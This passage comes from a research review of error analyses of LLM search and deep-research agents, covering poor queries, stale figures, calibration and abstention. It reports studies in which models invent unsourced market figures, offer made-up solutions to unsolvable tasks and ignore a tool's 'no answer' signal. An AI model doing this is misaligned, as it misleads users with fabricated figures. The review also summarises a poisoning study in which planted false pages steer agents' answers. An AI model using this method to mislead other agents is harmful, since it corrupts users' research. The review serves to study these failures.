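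Poor queries cause trouble more often with some kinds of questions than with others. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge looked for faults in runs by two agents. On BrowseComp, a test in which agents identify something from indirect clues, the judge found vague or poorly aimed queries in 47 of 100 runs by MiroThinker-30B and 41 of 100 by GPT-5-mini. On two other tests, GAIA and XBench-DS, it found them in no more than four runs per agent. *Explore Before Committing* likewise traced about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the choice of search direction.

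Most questions about companies name the company, so the agent starts much closer to the answer, but it can still fail to find it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* distinguishes agents that never reached any relevant document from agents that reached the right subject but missed the documents with the answer. The first group made up 55% to 67% of the cases in which an agent failed to find the answer. The second group probably makes up a larger share when the question names a company, because a search for the name will almost always return something relevant.

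The search engine's ranking also limits what an agent can find. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired a piece of research. The search engine's first 100 results contained 70% of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. One agent placed 57% of the right papers in those results near the top of its own ranking, and another placed 48%. So for every 100 right papers, the search engine missed about 30 and the agents passed over another 30 to 36. In one case, the search engine ranked two right papers first and fifth, and the second agent kept neither. Identifying the papers that inspired a project is partly a matter of judgment, so an agent may find it easier to choose a company's accounts from a list.

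An agent may also open the wrong result. In a case from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque, and the search results included three of the four pages with the evidence. The agent instead opened two sections of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In the same way, an agent researching a company could open a list of the largest companies in its market instead of the company's own accounts.

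Sometimes the agent cannot open the right page. The BBC uses a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to open, and it has threatened AI companies with legal action. In the news test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think this difference may partly reflect how far each developer respects such restrictions. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other pages usually had the same facts. When they don't, the agent has to use a page that may give a slightly different figure.

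The number of blocked pages varies with the subject. Yu and colleagues found that MiroThinker-30B lost 392 of its 4,666 steps on BrowseComp (8.4%) to pages that block automated access, but only 30 of 4,362 on GAIA (0.7%). Other pages load, but the agent cannot read them. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, an account of early versions of these products, describes a search for the original source of a claim that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The claim cited CyberSeek, a website with an interactive map. OpenAI's agent could not read the map and named the wrong source, while Perplexity's agent traced the figure to job advertisement data from the company Lightcast. Market research often depends on paid reports and interactive charts, so agents are likely to meet both obstacles there.

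Finally, an agent may stop before it reaches the right page. The judge in Yu and colleagues' study found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS, while MiroThinker-30B did so in one. GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the questions correctly and MiroThinker-30B 73%. GPT-5-mini sometimes answered correctly despite stopping early, since it was right in 41 runs but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of faults.

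Early stopping explains some models' errors well, but it hardly explains the errors of models that keep searching without finding the answer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one. The agents kept searching because they had not found the answer, but their new queries rarely helped. FutureSearch saw Perplexity's agent run essentially the same search six times when looking for the number of excess deaths in the United Kingdom.

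### Conflicting and planted sources

When an agent finds several figures, it has to choose one. Financial analysts usually trust a company's regulatory filings over its press releases, and its press releases over news articles. In AlphaEval's finance tasks, Lu and colleagues found that models did not consistently follow this order and treated all sources as equally credible. They also found that models gave more weight to the documents they read later, so a decisive figure in an early document could be left out of the report. Lu and colleagues do not say how often either problem occurred.

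Preferring filings to other sources would help only when both measure the same thing. In the question about Meta, the annual accounts are more authoritative than the slides, but they assign revenue to regions differently and would have given the wrong ratio. An agent has to check how each source defines the figure before choosing the more authoritative one.

Some misleading pages are deliberate. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* introduces the problem with the example of a company that plants false pages to mislead a competitor's market research agents, though its test used general questions rather than market questions. With false pages among more than 100,000 genuine documents, 22.9% of the larger model's answers matched the planted falsehood, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. When a model was certain to see a false page, about 80% of its answers matched the falsehood.

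After seeing a false page, the models in this test searched less and reported more confidence, even when they could find nothing to support the page. An accurate page about the wrong year or region might end a search in the same way if it seems to meet every condition in the question. The test used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Today's best models are much stronger and may be harder to mislead.

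### Is the search or the model at fault?

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. In one test, they repeated the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service with web search turned off. Accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, as its errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day on 25 questions. Random guessing would give 20%, so the chatbots could often infer the answer from prior knowledge.

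The test shows that the chatbots need search for many of these questions, but not why they still make mistakes when they have it. The Hindi results suggest a possible reason. Search helped least there, raising GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 percentage points, as one would expect if it often returned pages with the wrong details.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* provides stronger support. On the 366 questions where some of the six agents found a document with the answer and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. For five of the six agents, most errors (51.6% to 64.1%) occurred when the agent had found no such document, though these shares were lower than the 71.5% in the news test. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which had found a document with the answer in just over half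 of its errors.

Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their error types do not cleanly separate search faults from model faults, because the models write the queries and choose the sources. Separating them would require access to the products' search systems, which the companies do not give to outsiders.

The paper gives 11 wrong answers as examples of failures of retrieval and grounding. In at least four of them, the expected figure appears in the chatbot's reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included an estimate of 240 billion dollars a year for tariffs in one answer and the figure of 125 million for the Super Bowl in another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's included the budget of less than 5 million Canadian dollars. Grok 4, asked for the size of an 1813 land grant in Florida, found a grant of 5 acres, which matches the BBC's 2.02 hectares, but answered with a different grant of 350 acres.

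The researchers chose these 11 examples, so the four cases don't show how often this happens. But in all four, the chatbot already had the right figure and used another, so a better search engine would not have helped. This and the gap between agents that shared one search engine suggest that much of what the researchers count as retrieval failure comes from the model's poor choices about what to search for and which source to use.

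## Why do agents give outdated figures as current?

An agent can find the right company and the right kind of figure and still report last year's number. Stale-data substitution has at least four possible causes:

- A search fails, and the model answers from memory.
- The agent finds a current page, but the model keeps to an older fact from memory.
- The page the agent finds is itself out of date.
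- The agent misjudges which figure is the latest.

An old figure presented as current looks the same to the reader whatever caused the error. Few studies trace such errors back through an agent's steps, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that test one cause at a time.

### Failed searches

Lu and colleagues define their category of outdated facts by the first of these causes, and they explain the old Harvey funding round the same way.

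A model's training data is often too old to include current figures. The six chatbots in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues had knowledge cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, so by February 2026 their knowledge was 13 to 28 months out of date. GPT-5.2, one of the models in AlphaEval, has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so it could not have learned about a funding round in December from its training.

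Models' memory is also weak on facts that changed around the time of training. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked 12 models about medical advice that official bodies had reversed. Without retrieval, all 12 were almost perfect on reversals from years before their training. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 76%. Some of the recent reversals came after training, and the questions about them may also have been harder.

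A model may overestimate how recent its training data is. In the standard instructions that Suzgun and colleagues quote, xAI tells its model Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated. Anthropic's instructions give Claude a cutoff of August 2025, seven months later than the documented cutoff of the Claude model in the news test. A model that makes this error has less reason to search, although the researchers did not measure this effect.

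Newer models seem to rely less on memory. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how AI agents answer buyers' questions about businesses, put 90 such questions to seven OpenAI models that could choose whether to search. An LLM judge estimated that about half of GPT-4.1's answers came from memory, compared with a far smaller share of later models' answers. The study also cites Kaya's (2026) finding that, among ChatGPT sessions that included a search, the share with queries tied to the current year rose from 6% to 87% between January and May 2026. If that trend has continued, AlphaEval's results from early 2026 may overstate how often today's agents rely on memory.

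Many older tests would not reveal that an agent is answering from memory instead of searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that the clues in BrowseComp refer to fixed historical facts, so a model with enough stored knowledge can answer without searching. Each of LiveBrowseComp's own questions includes at least one clue about a recent event.

### Memory against a newer page

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several experiments on conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved text, which have given very different results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the names in a passage, models still answered from memory 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models a fluent passage that argued for a different answer, models followed it 96% of the time. The difference seems to come from the quality of the passage, because swapping names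 can leave text that no longer makes sense. The amount of text also matters. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages, fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory.

These results suggest that models will usually follow a current page, because genuine news articles about a company are fluent and an agent often finds several. More recent tests support this. In *RAGStress* (2026), five models answered 42.3% to 86.7% of questions correctly from memory, but all scored at least 98.6% when given a correct passage. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

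Models are more likely to rely on their memory when new information seems implausible, according to *Task Matters* (2025). This could be a problem with startups. Harvey's valuation, for example, more than doubled in ten months, and a model trained on the old figure might treat the new one as implausible and repeat the old one.

This kind of error was rare in the news test. Chatbots overrode the evidence in about 1% of all answers, and only some of those cases involved an outdated memory.

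### Old pages

Models' tendency to follow a page becomes a weakness when the page is old. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They first asked a model about each case without giving it a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a document that had once been accurate, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

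When shown the old document under a plain heading that gave its year, a Qwen model changed 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model changed 30%. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the models had learned in training raised the rates to 75% and 66%. Developers often include similar instructions in scaffolds because they want answers to be based on sources.

Knowing more gave a model little protection. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When four open models were told to follow the document, it overturned up to 91% of their correct answers in medicine but only 17% to 35% in software.

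The experiment did not cover company facts, where the danger could be greater. Its models already knew the right answer, but an agent looking up a recent funding round usually has no memory of it to check an old article against. In the case of PayPal's chief executive, the model's memory even matched the old article.

To test whether dates help, the researchers also showed four models the same document twice, changing only the current date so that the advice was valid in one version and had expired in the other. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

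The two large models could therefore apply an expiry date, but they rarely worked one out from the dates alone. To check that this information affected the answer, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the current date from the prompt where the advice was valid into the one where it had expired. This pushed the model back towards the old answer. Copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect.

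News articles about companies almost never indicate how long their facts will stay current. An article from February 2025 that values Harvey at 3 billion dollars contains no sign that the figure will be out of date by June. Quarterly revenue is safer because the period is part of the figure. Valuations, headcounts and the names of executives usually appear in the present tense, so they are probably the company facts most likely to become outdated without anyone noticing.

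An agent may give an outdated figure even when it has also found the current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Correct answers earned a point, wrong answers lost one, and admissions of ignorance scored zero. Adding an outdated passage alongside the current one cut performance by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each document, and told the model to prefer the newest information. The models date from 2024 and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so today's best models may do better.

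### Do models and search engines prefer newer pages?

Although dates have little effect on answers, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that models do take them into account when choosing pages. Seven models ranked 100 passages by relevance to a query. The researchers then added false publication dates, one year apart, from 2025 for the lowest-ranked passage to 1926 for the highest, and asked for a new ranking.

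Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list, one passage by 95 places. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. This effect is small for such an extreme test, because ranking by date alone would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

In a separate test, models no newer than GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 series chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers dated the passage a model had preferred 1980 and the other one 2025, up to 25% of the choices reversed on average, which shows a mild preference for newer pages. This preference may help an agent choose between two articles on a funding round, but it does not stop the agent from relying on an old article when the search results contain no newer one.

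Search engines also tend to favor recent pages, according to earlier work that Fang and colleagues cite. However, most page updates are minor, such as a corrected typo, and still reset the "last updated" date. A company profile with an old valuation can therefore look newer than the press release that gives the current figure.

When Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked documents by both relevance and date, outdated documents misled models less often, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. But the benefit became small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list.

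### A test with answers that change every day

Testing agents on current figures is difficult because the reference answers also go out of date. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by pairing each question with a short program that looks up the answer in a professional financial data service. The question's wording stays the same and refers to time only in phrases such as "the most recent trading day". The researchers rerun the programs every day and save the results as that day's reference answers. A language model helps write the questions but does not choose the answers.

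Each question is in Chinese and asks for a single figure, such as a share price, trading volume or interest rate. The researchers dropped question types that five models had all answered correctly in an early trial, so the test is harder than an ordinary set of lookups. Agents could search the web and open pages but had no access to the data service.

| Model | Correct answers with web search only |
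|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

Wang and colleagues do not state how many questions these scores cover. If they cover about 110, roughly the number available each day, each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

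From 14 to 16 September 2026, 109 questions had an answer on all three days, and 76 of those answers (70%) changed at least once. All 18 answers from daily trading data on American shares changed, as did 45 of 54 from the same kind of data on Hong Kong shares, while interest rates barely moved. The researchers chose figures they expected to change daily, so most facts about companies will stay current longer.

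To measure how quickly correct answers go out of date, the researchers graded each day's reference answers against the next day's. Even with an allowance for rounding, 66 of the 109 answers were wrong the first time and 68 the second. An agent that always gave the previous day's figure would therefore have scored about 38%. The models in the table scored almost twice that, so they were probably finding current figures for many of the questions.

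An old answer can also become correct again. Four answers from 14 September were wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th. One was the daily change in the price of a Hong Kong share, which rounded to −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 Hong Kong dollars on those three days. So a correct figure does not prove that the agent used a current source.

### Three dates behind one figure

The word "latest" is ambiguous because three dates can apply to a single figure, as Wang and colleagues found. The benchmark date is the day for which the question is asked. The request cutoff is the last day covered by the request to the data service. The observation period is the day or period that the figure describes.

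The newest figure can be the wrong answer. One question asked for the latest session's trading volume in a rarely traded Hong Kong share, code 08033. The reference answer was 372,000 shares on 14 September and 50,000 on both the 15th and the 16th. The request for the 16th covered that day, but the figure was still for the 15th, apparently because nobody traded the share on the 16th. An agent that found a web page showing zero volume for 16 September would have answered incorrectly, even though its figure was newer.

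The table gives the three dates for this share and two other kinds of figure.

| Figure | Benchmark date | Request cutoff | Observation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of Hong Kong share 08033 | 16 September | 16 September | 15 September |
| Prices of American shares | 16 September | 15 September | 15 September |
| Chinese bank deposit rate | 16 September | 16 September | 15 January |

The deposit rate of 1.30% was eight months old but still current, so an agent that rejected old figures would have rejected the right answer. Accepting a share price from January, however, would have made the answer badly wrong. To judge whether a figure is still current, an agent has to know how often that kind of figure changes. In company research, a chief executive's appointment may remain current for ten years and a revenue figure for three months.

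### Where the agents went wrong

The agents in LiveSearch rarely failed because they searched too little. Wang and colleagues report that the agents usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages. The paper describes three kinds of error but does not count how often each occurred.

Some agents reported the wrong session, such as a day without trades. Others used the wrong definition. For example, historical share prices depend on how a website adjusts them for events such as share splits, and agents took prices from sites that used a different method. To get the daily value of trading in an American share, agents multiplied the volume by the closing price instead of finding the reported value, which reflects prices throughout the day.

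Agents also trusted secondary sources without checking the original. When asked for the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some gave 1.247%, from a site that collects data from elsewhere. Other agents found the official figure, 1.2439%.

Only the first of these errors is about time. The published results allow a rough check on whether old figures were the main problem. The researchers tested three models on 85 questions on 14 and 16 September. If the agents often gave old figures, they should have done worse on the questions whose answers had changed than on the others. The table shows the number of correct answers on 16 September.

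| Model | Answer differed from 14 September (56 questions) | Answer was the same (29 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 (75%) | 15 (52%) |
| Kimi K3 | 39 (70%) | 18 (62%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 (73%) | 16 (55%) |

All three models did better on the answers that had changed. The two groups contain different kinds of question and the second is small, so the table does not prove that changing figures are easier. But nothing in it suggests that old figures caused most of the errors. The agents' instructions may have helped, since they stated the date and told the agents to rely on the evidence they found instead of memory.

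### Why 30% in one study and 1.8% in another?

Outdated facts account for about 30% of the retrieval failures in AlphaEval. In their news test, Suzgun and colleagues placed only 27 of 1,497 errors (1.8%) under temporal misalignment, their label for confused dates and outdated information. Those 27 errors amount to about one in every 470 answers. Progress in AI is unlikely to explain the gap, since the studies date from the same few months and both included Gemini 3 Pro. AlphaEval's percentage covers only retrieval failures, but this matters little, because leaving malformed answers out of the news test raises its share only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

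The news questions stated the date, for example "Today is February 10, 2026". This may have led the chatbots to search for recent articles, but stating the date does not reliably prevent outdated answers on its own. Old passages still misled the models tested by Ouyang and colleagues, which had the date. The model that named PayPal's former chief executive had also been told the date.

Search tool failures could explain more of the gap. GPT-5.2 reported "tool limitations" on some AlphaEval tasks, while the news test used each company's own search system. If searches failed more often in AlphaEval, its models had to supply more information from memory. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the tools failed, and Suzgun and colleagues do not break down the errors that their chatbots made without search.

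The format of the answers probably also contributed. If a chatbot recalls an old figure that is not among the five options, it may look again or choose another. When it writes an open report, it has no list of options to alert it to the error. Some of the extra errors after Suzgun and colleagues removed the options may have been old figures, but they did not sort these errors by type either.

The two studies can also label the same error differently. If a search finds nothing and the model gives an old fact from memory, the error counts as an outdated fact in AlphaEval, but a judge in the news test could call it a retrieval failure. If the agent finds an old article, the judge could call the error source divergence. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their 1.8% is probably too low for this reason. Among the errors labeled source divergence, they found confused dates, such as the date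 of a decree mistaken for the date of the vote before it.

Differences in labelling alone are unlikely to explain the gap. To reach 30%, the news test would need about 449 outdated facts, 422 more than it has. If all the missing cases had been labelled as source divergence, they would make up 86% of that category, but many cases in it involved a different language or scope instead. If some had also been labelled as retrieval failures or as answers in which the chatbot overrode the evidence, they would make up 35% of the three categories combined. That is possible, but no published count supports it.

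The biggest difference between the news test and company research may be the kind of facts involved. Many of the news questions concerned a single event from the previous day, such as where peace talks took place or what time a car crashed. No earlier version of such a fact exists, so a chatbot can get it wrong but can hardly give an outdated answer. Companies raise money in successive funding rounds, and reports of earlier rounds stay on the web. An agent that researches companies will meet far more facts of this kind than the news test contained, so the 1.8% figure is probably too low for such an agent.

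AlphaEval's 30% may overstate how common this error is, for a different reason. If it means 30% of about 130 failures, it represents about 39 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which Lu and colleagues found most prone to this error, ran in four of the 14 combinations, so a large part of the 30% could come from one model's repeated errors on a few questions.

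## Do models say so when they cannot find the answer?

When Claude Opus 4.6 gave Harvey's old funding round, it did not warn that the figures might be out of date. If it had added that it could find nothing newer than February 2025, the reader would have known to check them. A reader with time to check only five of 40 figures will probably choose the ones the agent marked as doubtful, so an error without a warning is more likely to end up in a client's report.

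### Calibration and abstention

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose an agent looks up 100 revenue figures. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90% and gets 45 right (75%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 50% and gets 20 right (50%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points for the first group, where the agent is overconfident, and 0 for the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers, which is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, even if many of its answers are wrong.

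Abstention means declining to answer. The graders in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count "I don't know," expressing strong doubt, and pointing out a fault in the question as abstention. If the agent in the example abstained on its 40 less certain figures, the error rate among the figures it gave would fall from 35% to 25%, but the reader would lose 20 correct figures.

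### Does a search tool make models overconfident?

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their knowledge cutoffs, with and without web search. The models also stated their confidence in each answer. The table shows results from August 2026.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
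|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Kale concludes that search makes models more accurate but also overconfident. Overconfidence alone cannot explain GPT-5's calibration error of 17 points, however. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it could be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average. Either it was underconfident on many answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of questions. The study is therefore weak evidence on its own.

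In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three ways: answering from memory, using a search tool, and using the tool after training that rewarded correct answers. On the general-knowledge questions it got wrong all three times, its average confidence was 88% from memory, 90% with search and 95% with search after the training.

The model's confidence in wrong answers fell when the researchers gave it mathematics problems and a tool for running code. On the 2024 AIME, it fell from 97% without the tool to 92% with it and 87% after training. The researchers attribute this to the definite feedback that running code gives, whereas a search returns noisy text. A crash shows the model that something is wrong, whereas a page about the wrong year looks much like a page about the right one.

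*The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one misleading page at the top of the search results. The models' calibration worsened markedly, but GPT-5 hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls compared with 6.45 without the page.

By contrast, *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites Lacombe and colleagues (2025), who found that search improved calibration on general questions. In TimeSeek's own tests, search helped with forecasts about the economy and sports but was often useless or harmful in politics and technology. These results probably mean that search raises a model's confidence regardless of what it finds, which improves calibration only when the pages answer the question.

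### Questions that contain a falsehood

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots notice a mistake in a question. They altered one detail in each of 100 news questions and gave the questions to four of the chatbots in their study. One question asked what percentage of Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The figure in the BBC article, 53%, came from the Center for Progressive Reform, not the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could decline to answer by choosing a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

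The four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of sound questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of questions with false premises, where random guessing would get about 17% right. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the share of questions on which each chatbot noticed the falsehood and still answered incorrectly.

| Chatbot | Correct | Noticed the falsehood | Noticed it but answered incorrectly |
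|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% | at least 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% | at least 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% | at least 32% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% | at least 17% |

Gemini 3 Pro noticed the most falsehoods, but Grok 4 was the most accurate. Noticing a falsehood and choosing the right option are separate steps, so a chatbot could see that the 53% figure came from another organization and still choose it. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the falsehood, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to its strong search results.

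The researchers counted a false premise as accepted unless the chatbot flagged or corrected it in its reasoning. By this count, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises. "Accepted" is a little strong, since Grok 4 correctly answered at least 11 questions without flagging the false premise.

The multiple-choice format may also undervalue chatbots that notice mistakes. In an open-ended report, "53%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform" would be better than declining to answer, but in this test 53% was a wrong answer.

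The researchers wrote these questions in English and designed them to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would get a bad answer. But people can easily put a false premise into a question about a company. For example, someone who asks how much Robin AI raised in its Series C assumes that the round succeeded.

### Questions with no answer

Zhan and colleagues built a test called DeepHalluBench, which includes 25 questions with no answer and 25 answerable questions of the same kind. To make the unanswerable ones, the researchers changed a condition in a solvable question, such as a date, so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions. They then spent about 30 minutes checking each one.

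The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions. The middle column is estimated from each system's overall rate of declining to answer, and could be off by a few questions because the researchers ran each question twice.

| Deep research system | Declined, of 25 unanswerable | Declined, of 25 answerable (estimate) | Correct, of 25 answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 7 | 3 |
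| Grok | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Salesforce | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Only the OpenAI and Qwen systems declined clearly more often when a question had no answer. Salesforce's system declined about as often whether or not an answer existed, so its refusals were not a useful sign that the answer was missing. Gemini's system declined some answerable questions but none of the unanswerable ones.

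Salesforce's system still had the highest overall score, 40%, although it answered none of the answerable questions. A program that declined every question would have scored 50%. When a system hedges too much, the reader avoids false answers but learns nothing. The answerable questions were very hard, though, and declining after a failed search is better than guessing.

When agents refuse to answer, they often give the right reason. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which has 889 unanswerable questions, 84.7% to 98.4% of refusals, depending on the model, identified what was wrong with the question. When they did not refuse, the agents made up an answer or kept searching until they reached their limit. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal.

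Some of the procurement problems in AlphaEval had no solution because their requirements conflicted. Lu and colleagues found that most responses offered a made-up "best effort" solution instead of reporting that none existed. A buyer could act on such a solution without realizing that it broke a requirement.

Search tools may contribute to the problem because they usually return their closest matches, even if none contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested seven agents with a tool that could instead report that it had no answer. When it did, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models usually abstained. The agents that did so gave 84% fewer made-up answers and were no less accurate on answerable questions. A direct instruction worked best, and a mild warning had no effect.

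Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer and stronger than Haiku 4.5, ignored the refusal and answered from memory. Lu and colleagues blame the same behavior for the outdated Harvey figures. A stronger model may therefore be more likely to fill a gap with an old fact, because it has more facts in memory.

### Questions with more than one answer

The agents in HopRefusalBench did worst on questions that left out necessary details, as company questions often do. A question about Meta's revenue in the United States and Canada, for example, has two official answers unless it specifies how to assign revenue to regions. An agent could ask which answer the user wants, or give both and explain the difference.

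*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether search agents ask for missing details. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure using only features it shares with something better known. The agent can search the web, put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user, or answer. GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.73% of its answers correct. When given the missing details at the start, GPT-5 reached 67.88% and OpenAI's o3 71.50%.

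Most models rarely asked questions. Grok 4 did so in 4.55% of its rounds. In a trial on 50 problems, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask eight questions before answering, while Claude Sonnet 4's improved only modestly. The questions also have to be useful. GPT-4o mini asked questions in 73.95% of its rounds but was right only 7.13% of the time.

Having a search tool seems to discourage models from asking questions. Of eight models tested with and without search, seven were more accurate when they could ask questions but not search. GPT-5 scored 25.24% without search and 13.73% with it. GPT-4o scored the same both ways.

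When the models in this test could not ask questions, a search tool reduced the calibration error of seven of the eight, partly because they got a few more answers right. All eight remained badly calibrated, with errors above 50 points.

These questions make the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers rewrote any that at least two of three models could answer without asking. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask more readily.

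### Invented market figures

A market report usually needs a figure for the market's size, but often no free source provides one. In AlphaEval's finance tasks, models filled such gaps with plausible but unsourced statistics, including a forecast for the worldwide market in online business software. Lu and colleagues do not count how often this happened.

Invented figures sometimes contradict each other. Analysts distinguish the total market for a kind of product from the part a company could serve and the smaller part it could realistically win. Lu and colleagues describe reports that put the total market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another, or that showed a company winning more of the market than it could serve. Each paragraph looked reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare sections to find the error.

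A citation can make a doubtful figure look reliable. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a paper on LLM judges, reproduces parts of an agent's report on video-editing software. The agent put Adobe Premiere Pro's market share at about 35%, Final Cut Pro's at about 25% and DaVinci Resolve's at about 15%, and cited five general market overviews and product reviews. The researchers found that these sources did not clearly support the percentages.

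The percentages may still be correct, but the passage does not specify whether they are shares of users or of revenue. The "about" before each number is a weak hedge because it suggests a small rounding error, when the doubt is whether the figure has any basis.

The same report was better on market size. It gave a range of 2.5 to 3.65 billion dollars for 2025, with a note that the figure depended on what the estimate included, so the reader can see why the sources disagree. The researchers still criticized the report for not explaining how the estimates were made.

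### How scoring rewards guessing

Many tests and training methods give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Always guessing therefore gives a model the highest expected score. The training that raised the small Qwen model's confidence in its wrong answers used this kind of rule.

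Training models to reason at length may also make them less likely to abstain from answering. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that such training made models worse at abstaining and that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The paper's own tests on questions that involve images gave similar results.

AlphaEval's scoring has a similar weakness. False statements do not reduce a report's score, so a cautious model such as Gemini 3 Pro gets little credit for flagging uncertainty.

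A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a model loses one point for a wrong answer, as in the test by Ouyang and colleagues, guessing raises its expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Xuan and colleagues made the reward depend on the model's stated confidence, *q*, which runs from 0 to 1. With the rule's two weights set to 1, a correct answer scores 1 + (1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one scores −*q*². A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%.

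If a model's real chance of being right is *p* and it states a confidence of *q*, its average reward under this rule is *p* + 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The researchers trained three small Qwen models with rewards based on confidence, and calibration error fell by up to 68%. With this particular rule, the models stayed about as accurate as those trained only to be correct.

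The rule still encourages the model to answer every question, because a guess with zero confidence can never lose points, so it trains the model to hedge rather than abstain. Hedging may be better for company research, because an old valuation with a clear warning gives the reader a starting point that a refusal would not.

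## How do correct facts get tied to the wrong company, figure or source?

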